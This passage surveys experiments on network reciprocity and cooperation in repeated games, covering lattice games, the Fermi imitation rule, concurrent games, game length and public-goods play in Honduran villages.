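*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reaches a more positive conclusion from four experiments with at least 100 players each. It reports that cooperation stabilises once the return from the game exceeds the average number of neighbours. It attributes this to direct reciprocity, in which people cooperate with those who cooperated with them. The Fermi rule has no such threshold on a regular graph, so evidence for the threshold would not support the rule.

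Reciprocity is difficult on these lattices because a player has to choose the same action for all her neighbours, so she cannot punish one defector without hurting the others. The same paper notes that separate decisions for each neighbour have raised cooperation in fixed networks. Playing several games at once can also make cooperation harder. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, had 316 students in the UK play repeated games with one or two partners. Students who played two games at the same time cooperated less than those who played one, whether they played both with the same partner or with different ones.

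The German games may also have ended too soon for cooperation to recover. Helbing and Yu simulated players who copy the best earner, using the fitted decline in exploration, and found that cooperation could recover after about 40 rounds. They therefore recommended at least 60 rounds. By round 40, the share of choices that departed from copying the best earner would have fallen from 38 to about 8 per cent. Cooperation did not recover in later experiments, which lasted 47 to 60 rounds, but these did not fully test the prediction because it also requires self-play, which none of the experiments included.

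Most participants were students, and researchers have only recently begun to run such games at scale with other populations. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) studied groups of five in 134 Honduran villages. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute up to 12 lempiras to a public good. Some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation, so an average over groups can hide very different outcomes. Their theory includes the intensity of Fermi imitation as a parameter, but the players were not arranged on a lattice, so the experiment does not test whether clusters protect cooperators.
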